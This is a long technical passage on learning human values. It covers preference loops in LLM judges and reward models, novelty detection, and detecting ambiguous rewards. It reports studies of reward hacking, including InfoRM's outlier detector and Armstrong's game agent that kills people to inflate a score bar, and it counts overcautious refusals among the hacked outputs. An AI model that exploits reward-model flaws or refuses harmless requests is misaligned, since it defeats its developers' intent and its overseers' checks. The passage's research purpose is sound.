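where dᵢ is the number of rivals that option i beats minus the number that beat it. Jiang and colleagues take this formula from earlier work by Kendall and Smith. Suppose A, B and C form a loop and all three beat D. The differences are 1, 1, 1 and −3, and their squares add up to 12. The formula gives 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 cyclic triple out of four. Coin tosses would make a quarter of all triples cyclic on average, so a count means little without that comparison.

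The count treats a 51 per cent majority the same as a 99 per cent one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) raises this objection with the example of a judge that always prefers A to B and B to C. The count records a violation whether the judge prefers A to C with probability 0 or 0.49, though a slightly higher probability would remove the violation in the second case. The paper therefore adds a measure of how far the probabilities depart from transitivity.

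### Measuring what no ranking can explain

Log-odds give a measure of inconsistency that accounts for the strength of preferences. If people choose A over B with probability p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals r(A) − r(B), the difference between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. The score differences around a triangle must sum to zero, because (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0. For the loop with 70 per cent majorities, each step has log-odds of 0.847, so the sum is 3 × 0.847 = 2.54 instead of zero.

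HodgeRank, a method from Jiang and colleagues, splits the log-odds into a ranking part, which some set of scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which no scores can. In a triangle with equal numbers of comparisons, the cyclic part of each step is the average of the three log-odds, and the ranking part is the remainder. The cyclic share is the sum of the squared cyclic parts divided by the sum of the squared log-odds.

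| A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum around the triangle | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 1.29 | 35% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 2.54 | 100% |

The middle row contains no loop, since majorities rank A first, B second and C third. Its log-odds are 0.847 for A over B, 0.847 for B over C and −0.405 for C over A. Subtracting their average, 0.430, leaves 0.418, 0.418 and −0.835. Scores of 0.835 for A, 0.418 for B and 0 for C reproduce these differences, but they predict that 60 per cent of answers will favour A over B, 60 per cent B over C and 70 per cent A over C, when the actual figures were 70, 70 and 60. The scores therefore give the right order but the wrong strengths of preference, which matters to an agent that weighs a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

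For larger sets, a least-squares regression finds the scores that leave the smallest cyclic part. Jiang and colleagues tried this on six films from Netflix's ratings. When they compared films by the proportion of viewers who rated one above the other, the cyclic share was 0.30. The largest inconsistencies involved *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose order also varied between ranking methods. For another way of comparing the films, Jiang and colleagues report a cyclic share of 1.15, which is impossible under their own definition, so the figures are best read as an illustration.

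The split can also show which parts of a ranking to trust. In an example from the paper, gourmets' combined preferences might form loops among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all gourmets prefer the luxury foods to the fast food. An agent could then rely on the ranking between the two groups but not on the order within either.

Checking triangles can miss longer loops when some pairs are absent from the data. If people compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, there is no triangle to test, even if the four majorities form a loop. The regression would still detect the loop, because the four log-odds around it don't sum to zero. Many preference datasets for language models contain only one pair of answers per prompt, so neither test can find a loop in them. To run these tests, developers have to collect extra comparisons among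 the same answers.

Noise inflates the cyclic part too. Developers can estimate how large a cyclic share arises by chance by simulating answers from the best-fitting scores, with the same number of comparisons as in the real data. The log-odds are infinite for pairs with unanimous answers, so those pairs need a small correction or a different measure of strength.

### Measurements on language models

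Developers use language models to judge answers and to stand in for people whose preferences have been described in words. Contradictions in a model's choices can then enter the reward that another system learns.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, the newest from 2024, on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They usually asked a model to choose between two outcomes ten times in each order. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed loops, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A single utility function fitted to each model's choices also predicted those choices better for larger models than for smaller ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven newer models and four subjects, including religion and public policy. The fitted rankings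 predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and no model scored below 88.9 per cent on any subject.

A ranking can be highly accurate overall even when the options that matter most form a loop. Suppose an agent has 50 options, and the only loop is among the top three. A ranking can match the majority in 1,224 of the 1,225 pairs, or 99.9 per cent, and only one of the 19,600 triples is cyclic. But an agent looking for the best option will be choosing among the three in the loop.

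Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that one can nearly always fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between the versions in each of 100 such "ladders" and 30 fixed statements. If a model prefers better versions to worse ones, its chance of choosing a version over the same fixed statement should never fall as the versions improve.

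Across 16 model configurations, the chance never fell in 59.5 per cent of cases on average. The figures ranged from 10.1 per cent for a model without instruction training to 80.1 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could identify which versions were better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without reasoning, ranked two versions of the same outcome correctly 99 per cent of the time but passed the test against outside statements in only 41.3 per cent of cases. Reasoning raised this to 58.6 per cent, but it lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

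This test is very strict, because one changed answer out of 20 can fail a whole ladder. A smooth upward trend fitted most of the data well, and 77 per cent of cases showed a statistically significant rise. So the results don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues as sharply as the headline figures suggest. A single ranking can explain most choices between very different outcomes and still fail on small improvements. An agent that searches for ever better versions of an outcome would have to compare many such small improvements.

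Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each task. The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of the two percentages. The middle row of the table above violates this condition, because 60 is less than 70.

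Nearly all the models violated the condition more than noise would explain, and violations remained with the wording and order held fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test rules out only noise that is the same for every option. Mazeika and colleagues' utility model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, which can violate the condition without any loop. Suppose the average values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and their standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 5. Then A beats B 92 per cent of the time and B beats C 58 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 65 per cent of the time. The loop among the athlete, executive and old woman is stronger evidence because that utility model cannot produce a loop at any noise levels.

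Ford and colleagues found a different kind of contradiction by asking for amounts of money. They gave six language models a description of a person's preferences and asked for the most this person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If one flight is worth $400 to the person and another $450, she should be indifferent when the second costs $50 more. If a model answered $120 instead, no single set of dollar values would fit all three of its replies.

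They also compared the direct answer for two offers with the sum of the answers along a chain of intermediate offers. Taken together, the answers showed large inconsistencies, especially between the two types of question, and more repetitions would not remove them. A model can fail this test without any loops, since it can rank every flight consistently and still give incompatible amounts. The test assumes that each extra dollar paid reduces an offer's value by the same amount, which is a simplification for large sums.

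### Judges and reward models

When a language model judges other systems, evaluators often save effort by comparing every system with one baseline. If the judge's preferences contain a loop, the choice of baseline can change the ranking. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With B as the baseline, A wins and C loses, so A comes first. With C as the baseline, B comes first, and with A as the baseline, C does. Chawla and colleagues cite *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* as evidence that real rankings depend on the baseline in this way. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4 showed significant non-transitivity as a judge, and using six prompt templates to reduce it brought only limited improvement.

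An ordinary reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so its predictions for one prompt never contain loops, even if the preferences of the people who trained it do. To find those loops, developers have to test the comparisons used to train the model. They can also test whether its scores change when they reword an answer without changing its meaning. Ford and colleagues did not test reward models, so their results don't show how common such failures are.

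### Models that keep the disagreement

One alternative is a general pairwise preference model, which takes two answers together and outputs the probability that people prefer the first to the second. Its only requirement is that P(A over B) and P(B over A) add up to 1, so it can reproduce the 70 per cent loop exactly. But it needs more data, because 50 options have 1,225 pairwise probabilities but only 50 scores.

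The 70 per cent loop also leaves the agent without a best option. One proposed solution is to choose at random, with probabilities set so that no fixed option would win more than half of its comparisons against the agent's choice. For this loop, the agent would choose A, B and C with equal probability. For example, its choice would win against A (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5 of the time, counting A against itself as a tie. This solves the mathematical problem, but people may not want a lottery to settle a moral disagreement.

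A mixture model keeps several complete rankings and gives each a weight. In Chawla and colleagues' version, the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))]

where πₖ is the weight of ranking k, θᵢₖ is the score of option i in that ranking, and αₖ is the probability of a random answer. Three rankings with weights of one third can reproduce the majorities of Ann, Ben and Cara. No mixture of this kind can reproduce the 70 per cent loop exactly, for the reason given earlier: each ranking supports at most two of its three steps.

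Fitting the model to human answers in the moral dilemmas gave three rankings. The largest, with a weight of 59 per cent, favored saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favored saving doctors, executives and other high-status people over them. The third, with the remaining 15 per cent, had no such clear pattern. The language model Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, close to the largest human one. An agent that learned from Gemma's answers could summarize them easily but would see no sign of the minority view.

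Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *General Alignment Has Hit a Ceiling; Edge Alignment Must Be Taken Seriously*, argue that this kind of averaging erases minority values and can produce behaviour that matches no group of users. Their position paper reports no new measurements, but the moral dilemmas show the kind of division that an average would hide.

Finding several rankings doesn't necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values, because Chawla and colleagues also found them in factual tasks. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and forty-first in the one with the most weight, although Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. An agent should correct this kind of factual confusion instead of preserving it as a point of view. A mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking in most cases, but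 the researchers have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models. In simulations, their method also became less reliable with five rankings, the maximum it allowed.

A third approach, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced it to account for hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' judgements but is absent from the model's input, such as whether an annotator is judging helpfulness or safety. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators would score answer A at 3, the rest would score it at −5, and everyone would score answer B at 0. The average score of A is 0.6, which puts it above B. The distribution shows that 30 per cent of annotators consider A much worse than B, so a cautious agent could choose B. It doesn't show which annotators disagree or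 whether they disagree about values, facts or the meaning of the question.

### Consistent rankings without evidence

A ranking can pass all of these tests and still be arbitrary where the evidence doesn't settle the order. Whether the coffee robot's reward function adds or subtracts points for a broken vase, it ranks all outcomes without a loop, and the robot makes the same choice every time a developer repeats the question.

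Similarly, if people compare options only within two separate pairs, the cyclic share is zero no matter how the scores rank one pair against the other. Ford and colleagues make the same kind of point about their own test, which measures whether preferences are coherent, not whether they are accurate for the person concerned. Developers can detect this kind of gap only by comparing the new situation with the training data, or separately trained models with each other.

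## Detecting unfamiliar situations

A novelty detector compares a new input with the training data, scores how unfamiliar it is, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Developers rarely have examples of the situations they want to catch, so they usually set the threshold using familiar data held back from training. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for that data will flag about 1 per cent of familiar inputs by mistake, but developers can't tell from it how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will miss.

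### The model's own confidence

The cheapest detector uses a classifier that developers have already trained. The classifier gives each class a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

This detector stores only the classifier's weights. It flags an input if the largest class probability is too low, for example lower than for 95 per cent of held-out familiar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) cites this maximum probability as a baseline for classification tasks.

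A low maximum class probability shows that an input is close to the boundary between two classes, not that it is far from the training data. Suppose a sorting machine's score for "rube" minus its score for "blegg" is 2x, where x measures how red the object is. At x = 1, typical of a rube, the machine gives "rube" a probability of 0.88. At x = 5, far redder than anything in training, the probability rises to 0.99995. Similarly, Holtman's classifier, which tells cats from dogs by their colour, would label a white cat as a dog with the same confidence as it labels a white dog.

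A reward model predicts a probability for each comparison instead of each class, and the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over A) can serve as its confidence. This confidence is 0.5 for two equally good answers to a familiar cooking question, but it may be close to 1 for two unfamiliar legal contracts if the model prefers the longer one.

### Distance from the training data

Other detectors use a network's features, the numbers it computes from an input before its final layer. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of every training input and measures how far a new input is from the closest ones. The Mahalanobis distance needs only two summaries of the training features: their mean m, and their covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For a new input with features z, the squared distance is

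D² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. For a point (a, b), the formula becomes (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19. The point (1, 1) has a D² of 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05, while (1, −1) has a D² of 3.8/0.19, or 20. Each coordinate is only one standard deviation from its mean, so a detector that checked the features one at a time would flag neither point. Straight-line distance doesn't separate them either, since both are √2 from the mean.

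The Mahalanobis distance can therefore reveal an exception to a correlation, such as a blue cube in a factory where cubes have nearly always been red. The stronger the correlation, the more the exception stands out. At a correlation of 0.99, the D² of (1, −1) is 200. In Armstrong's sorting example the correlation is perfect, so S has no inverse, and engineers would have to add a small constant to its diagonal before using the formula.

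If the training features follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each feature, which can be used to set a threshold. With two features, 1 per cent of familiar inputs have a D² above 9.21. About 59 per cent of familiar inputs have a larger D² than (1, 1), but only about one in 22,000 has a D² as large as that of (1, −1).

Real features often form several clusters. In a training set with equal numbers of rubes and bleggs, the mean lies halfway between them. A purple object with a shape between a cube and an egg would have a D² near 0, although nothing in the training set resembles it. Engineers can avoid this by using a separate mean for each class.

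This distance is also mathematically linked to an undetermined reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the two correlated features. Because the features usually rise and fall together, the training data narrow down the sum of the two weights but leave their difference uncertain, and the reward at (1, −1) depends on that difference. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) shows that, if the reward is a weighted sum of features and other simplifying assumptions hold, the gap between the estimated reward and the lowest reward still plausible given the comparisons is proportional to D. In this example, the gap at (1, −1) is about 4.4 times as large as at (1, 1).

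### Outliers in a reward model's features

Miao and colleagues used the distance to detect reward hacking, in which a language model earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into 128 or 256 features and computes the reward from those alone. Training aims to maximize

I(features; preference) − β × I(answers; features | preference)

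where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Features that help to predict the raters' choices increase this quantity. Other details about the answers reduce it, and β controls how strongly.

The detector stores the mean and covariance of the features of the language model's answers from before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, it computes D² for each new answer and uses the chi-squared distribution to find the probability that a familiar answer would be at least as far from the mean. It flags the answer if that probability is below 0.01. With 128 features, this means a D² above about 168, compared with an average of 128 for familiar answers. The proportion of flagged answers, which Miao and colleagues call the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), measures how severe the hacking is. Without hacking, it should be about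 1 per cent.

The method was tested on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In every combination of model and dataset, the hacked answers were outliers. In a comparison of distance measures on one model and dataset, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked answers from normal ones. Straight-line distances for the two groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for nearly all answers.

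When the researchers trained a language model with an ordinary reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training at that point improved the model's answers, as judged by GPT-4, more than the usual penalty for drifting from the original model did. InfoRM kept the MOP low throughout training when β was at least 0.1.

InfoRM also led to better answers. With Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the answers trained with InfoRM in 58.5 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and those trained with an ordinary reward model in 13.9 per cent, with ties in the rest. Adding a distance penalty, which subtracts a multiple of D from the reward, helped further, mainly on prompts that test harmlessness, where the version with the penalty won 39.2 per cent of comparisons against the version without it and lost 16.3 per cent. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, InfoRM without the distance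 penalty won only 29.7 per cent of harmlessness comparisons against an ordinary reward model with the usual drift penalty and lost 37.8 per cent.

The evidence for InfoRM as a detector is weaker than the consistent pattern suggests. GPT-4 both labelled the hacked answers and judged the final ones, and Miao and colleagues plot the MOP but don't give rates of false alarms or misses. They also transformed the features in a way that makes hacked answers stand out, and removed extreme answers from the reference set to bring its distribution closer to normal. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is therefore approximate. Developers can't simply add the test to an existing reward model, because outliers among an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably indicate hacking.

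People's preferences about the hacked answers were also well defined, since few would want a repetitive or evasive reply. The experiment therefore shows that distance can reveal where a reward model is wrong about well-defined preferences, but not that it can detect where people have no preference. Compression may even hide some of these gaps. If no training comparison depended on a vase, a network that keeps only what predicts the raters' choices need not keep information about vases.

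### A boundary around the training data

Support vector data description (SVDD) draws a boundary around familiar inputs without needing examples of anything else. It looks for a small sphere in feature space that contains most of the training inputs by minimizing

R² + C × Σ ξᵢ

where R is the sphere's radius and ξᵢ is the amount by which the squared distance of training input i from the centre exceeds R², or 0 if the input is inside. A larger C makes it more costly to leave inputs outside. With n training inputs, setting C to 1/(0.05n) leaves at most 5 per cent of them outside, so developers choose the threshold before training begins. The detector then stores the centre and the radius, and flags any new input that is further from the centre than R.

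A plain sphere treats all directions alike, so it can't detect the broken correlation between the two features, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the centre. SVDD can fit irregular data more closely by using a kernel, a function that measures similarity between inputs, but the detector must then also store the training inputs that lie on or outside the boundary.

Deep SVDD instead trains a neural network to place familiar inputs close to a fixed centre, and developers can set the threshold at a percentile of the distances for held-out inputs. They need to prevent the network from placing every possible input exactly at the centre, because it would then achieve a perfect training score but never flag anything.

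### Reconstruction and prediction errors

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then tries to restore it. Developers train it on familiar inputs, then record its errors on other familiar inputs held out from training. The error is the squared difference between an input and its reconstruction. The detector flags a new input as unfamiliar if its error is larger than, say, 99 per cent of the recorded errors.

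The method works only if the network restores unfamiliar inputs badly, which may not happen. An autoencoder that has learned to reproduce edges and patches of colour may restore an unfamiliar vase quite well. The error also depends on how much of the image is new, regardless of how much the new part matters to anyone, so new wallpaper can produce a larger error than a small vase.

A detector can check whether an agent's actions have the expected effects. Haider and colleagues trained five neural networks to predict a simulated robot's next state from its current state and action. Their detector draws 200 predictions from each network, compares them with the actual next state, and uses the smallest squared error as its score, so one good prediction is enough for a transition to count as familiar.

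The detector was tested on four simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, in which the robot's mass, its actions or the forces on it were changed partway through an episode. Performance was measured by the AUC, the probability that a disturbed transition gets a higher score than a normal one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses. For severe disturbances, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.96, compared with 0.65 to 0.93 for a nearest-neighbour detector with the same information. For changes of about 1 per cent, the AUC was close to 0.5, but these changes barely affected the robot's performance, so missing them did little harm.

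Detectors that flag uncommon states sometimes did worse than guessing. One that fitted a normal distribution to the training states had an AUC of 0.27 for small disturbances to the pole-balancing task. At the start of each episode, the robot briefly moves into a stable position. The detector gave these ordinary movements higher anomaly scores than the actual disturbances because they make up so little of the data.

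The choice of threshold made a large difference too. Haider and colleagues compared thresholds set at the mean error on held-out familiar data, the largest error, and 1.5 times the largest. The largest error worked best on three tasks, but the mean worked better on the fourth, a running robot. Episodes in that task were much longer, so there was more held-out data, which contained more extreme errors and pushed the maximum too high. A percentile of the errors would depend less on the amount of data.

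### What a detection guarantee assumes

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) claims a guaranteed detection rate. Its detector is meant to catch both states that the agent rarely visited in training and environments where the same action has different effects. It has five conditional variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and restore the agent's next state given its current one.

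After training these networks, developers run the agent in the training environment for M more steps and store all 5M reconstruction errors in ascending order. They choose δ between 0 and 1 and set the threshold to the error at position δ × 5M. In use, the detector flags a transition only if all five errors reach the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, about 95 per cent of the stored errors are above the threshold, so a single autoencoder would flag about 95 per cent of familiar transitions. Requiring all five errors to reach the threshold would reduce this to about 77 per cent if the errors were independent. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate makes false alarms common.

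The guarantee assumes that the stored errors are representative of the training environment and that unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as large as familiar ones. The second assumption can't be checked using the stored errors, because they all come from familiar transitions. Even if both assumptions hold, using five autoencoders weakens the guarantee, because the detector misses an unfamiliar transition if any one of them gives an error below the threshold. If each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of a miss could be as high as 25 per cent.

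In tests on four simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes each, the overall AUC was between 0.76 and 0.88. This was higher than the AUC of any of the four rival detectors, although most of the rivals' averages covered fewer kinds of unfamiliarity. One rival was better at detecting randomly altered actions on three of the tasks. These results show that the scores help distinguish unfamiliar situations from familiar ones, but they don't test the guarantee, because an AUC averages over all thresholds.

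The most important assumption for a value-learning agent is that the reward for each state stays the same in deployment. The method can detect that the world behaves differently, but not that the reward for a state was never determined. Sometimes both happen, as on the slippery floor from the earlier example, where more frequent spills make two reward functions that fit the training data disagree. A detector might notice the change, but it would need to see several spills, because one carry in ten also ended in a spill during training.

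### Checking where a plan leads

An agent that checks only its current situation may discover a problem too late. Armstrong illustrates this with a video game in which people enter from the left and must leave on the right before they expire. The player can drill through obstacles or blow up a person, which clears obstacles but also kills anyone nearby. A yellow score bar grows whenever someone escapes, and a large yellow frowning face appears after each explosion.

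Armstrong's agent learned a reward function from recordings of a human player who saved people by drilling. The function identified rescues in held-out recordings almost perfectly, but it mainly responded to the growing yellow bar. The frowning face covered the bar with yellow and produced an even higher reward than a rescue, so the agent blew everyone up when it learned to maximize the reward.

Before each explosion, the screen looks much like the screens in the training recordings. A detector that checks only the current screen would therefore raise no alarm until someone had died. To prevent this, the agent has to check the states its plan would lead to, especially those with high rewards.

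Searching for high rewards also makes errors more likely to matter. Suppose one in every 1,000 reachable states has a mistakenly high reward, higher than that of any genuinely good state. An agent that picks a state at random will pick one of these 0.1 per cent of the time, but an agent that picks the best of 10,000 random states will almost certainly do so. A detector that works well on ordinary inputs may therefore have a much harder task once an agent starts optimizing.

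Armstrong's agent compares high-reward images from its own play with high-reward images from the training recordings. He trained a classifier on about 400 images of each kind from levels 0 to 9, and as many from levels 10 to 19. The classifier learned to distinguish the agent's images from the training images almost at once, but took longer to distinguish the two groups of levels. The agent's high-reward states therefore differed from those in training by more than the usual variation between levels.

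As Armstrong points out, such a difference may also mean that the agent has found a better way to do what people want. To find out, the agent could show both sets of images to a human and ask. In his experiment, it instead added its own high-reward images to the training data as examples of low reward, then learned a second reward function. Maximizing this new reward led it to drill constantly, which saves nearly as many people as careful play. The classifier could not easily distinguish the resulting high-reward images from those in training.

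The agent still couldn't be sure which reward function was right, so Armstrong tried several ways of combining them. Maximizing the lower of the two rewards saved almost everyone, while giving the original reward twice the weight of the new one was disastrous.

The correction changed the agent's behaviour more than its understanding of the goal. A commenter who reran the code found that the reward function still responded to the growing bar alone, with a score of 0.58 before the correction and 0.60 after. It gave almost no reward for a rescue in which the bar stayed still. No recording contained such a rescue, so punishing explosions could not teach the agent that the bar was irrelevant. Adding as few as 40 edited images of rescues with a frozen bar made the reward function respond less to the bar and more to the rescue.

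This kind of check needs a simulator or a good model of the world. Haider and colleagues note that learned models predict well over short periods but much worse over long ones. A model could therefore wrongly predict that a plan leads only to familiar states. Checking each new state as the agent reaches it can catch some of these errors, but only after the agent has acted.

### Unfamiliar is different from undefined

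The table shows how a perfect novelty detector would handle each combination of familiar or unfamiliar input and defined or undefined preference.

| Input | Preference | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Defined | A coffee robot sees mugs on its usual worktop | No alarm, correctly |
| Unfamiliar | Defined | The owner puts up new wallpaper, which doesn't affect the task | Unnecessary alarm |
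| Unfamiliar | Undefined | A vase appears, and the training data fit any value for breaking it | Useful alarm |
| Familiar | Undefined | The agent faces a common moral dilemma on which annotators always split | No alarm, wrongly |

A better novelty detector can't correct the two mistakes, because the detector already correctly classifies the wallpaper as new and the dilemma as familiar. Training on many different wallpapers would stop the false alarms, but developers would first have to realize that wallpaper doesn't matter. The robot's original data don't show this, because they contain neither new wallpaper nor vases. A person knows from experience elsewhere that only the vase deserves attention.

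When annotators are evenly split on a dilemma, collecting more answers only makes it more familiar to the agent, so developers have to look for disagreement in the individual answers instead.

A novelty alarm is a reason to investigate whether the reward is determined, for example by comparing an ensemble of separately trained reward models. The reward may be undetermined even when there is no alarm.

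## Detecting ambiguity by comparing rival reward functions

A detector can also look directly for an undetermined reward. It keeps several reward functions that fit the training evidence equally well and flags a state if they score it differently. If one of them penalizes broken vases and another doesn't, the evidence doesn't determine how much a vase is worth. The detector wouldn't flag new wallpaper as long as none of the reward functions depends on it.

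### Inductive ambiguity identification

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this problem "inductive ambiguity identification". They illustrate it with a well-known parable about a neural network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well. All the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to judge brightness. The paper also repeats a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory made microscope slides of different kinds of bug on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

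A more accurate classifier wouldn't have helped, since brightness predicted every training label. Taylor and colleagues want a system that notices its data contain no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and asks about them. They also want it to ask only when necessary.

Two existing methods come close to detecting ambiguity reliably. An active learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and asks for labels that would rule some of them out, such as the label of an American tank on a sunny day. A conformal predictor gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time, so an ambiguous image tends to get more than one label. But most guarantees for active learning hold only if the hypotheses are very simple or new examples resemble the training data. Conformal prediction also requires roughly this resemblance, which could be lost if the Soviets began to disguise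 their tanks after learning about the classifier. Taylor and colleagues add that being right 95 per cent of the time is not enough when a single error could be very harmful.

### Rival rewards in the sorting task

In Armstrong's sorting machine example, suppose the detector considers three rewards, "count red", "count smooth" and "count cubes", and gives each a probability of 1/3. All three fit the training data, because every rube in it is a red, smooth cube and every blegg is a blue, furred egg.

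| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Count cubes | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Blue, smooth cube | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The detector flags the two mixed objects but not the ordinary rubes and bleggs. If "count smooth" were missing from the set, the red, furred cube would score 1 under both remaining rewards, so the standard deviation would be 0 and the detector would miss the ambiguity.

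If the detector compared every reward that fits the data, it would flag everything. For example, if "count every red object except the one that arrives next Tuesday" joined the other three rewards, an ordinary rube arriving that day would get scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Similar rewards exist for every other day and object, so designers have to decide which rivals are plausible.

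They also have to decide what counts as disagreement. Suppose one reward function gives option A 3 points and option B 2, and another gives them 103 and 102. The scores for A have a standard deviation of 50, yet both functions put A ahead of B by 1 point. The detector should therefore compare the differences between the available options' scores. Disagreement about these differences matters only if it could change the decision. If the machine must choose between a red, furred cube and an ordinary blegg, the cube leads by 1, 0 and 1 points under the three reward functions. The blegg never scores higher, so the machine can take the cube without resolving the ambiguity.

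### Learning that can answer "don't know"

MIRI's researchers saw a partial solution in "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh, in *Knows What It Knows*, introduced in 2008. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presents it as a game. At the start, someone picks a true model h* from a set of hypotheses H that the learner knows. In each round, the learner receives an input x whose true answer is y = h*(x), a number between 0 and 1. For example, y could be the probability that a person would label x as a rube. The learner has two options:

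- It can give an estimate of y. If the estimate is wrong by more than a fixed tolerance ε, the learner loses the game.
- It can answer "don't know". It then sees one human label, which is 1 with probability y and 0 otherwise.

The learner must avoid losing while answering "don't know" only a limited number of times. It keeps every hypothesis that has done well so far and gives an estimate only when they all agree to within the tolerance.

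Suppose H contains the three rewards from the sorting task, the owner's labels are always reliable, and she wants cubes. When a red, furred cube arrives, the hypotheses disagree, so the learner answers "don't know". The owner labels it 1, which rules out "count smooth". The remaining two hypotheses disagree about a blue, smooth cube, and her label for it rules out "count red", so the learner never has to ask again. Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with reliable labels a learner with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions. Noisy labels require more questions, since a single answer can't show whether a probability is 0.5 or 0.7.

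This limit is of little use when N is huge. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives a worst case in which a KWIK learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it can be sure. Suppose objects have 20 yes-or-no features and exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations is valuable. The learner might have to ask about 1,048,575 combinations. A learner allowed one mistake would call every object worthless until it was wrong, and would then know the answer. According to Taylor and colleagues, efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite sets or linear functions of a few features. Neural networks are far too complex to be among them.

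### What KWIK assumes

KWIK does not appear to need independent examples from a single fixed distribution, although *Ambiguity Detection*, a proposal for more cautious classifiers, objects that it does. Li and colleagues designed the framework for settings where the learner's own exploration affects which examples it sees. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* also notes that the examples can depend on each other in complex ways, and Taylor and colleagues list this as an advantage of KWIK. The advantage matters for a value-learning agent because the agent's actions largely determine which situations it meets.

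Realizability, the assumption that the true model is in H, does cause trouble. Suppose the owner wants dark objects, and none of the three hypotheses uses darkness. If both cubes in the example are dark, she labels each 1, and the learner again settles on "count cubes". No other hypothesis remains that could score a new object differently, so when a glowing cube arrives, the learner confidently gives it 1 point, although the owner considers it worthless.

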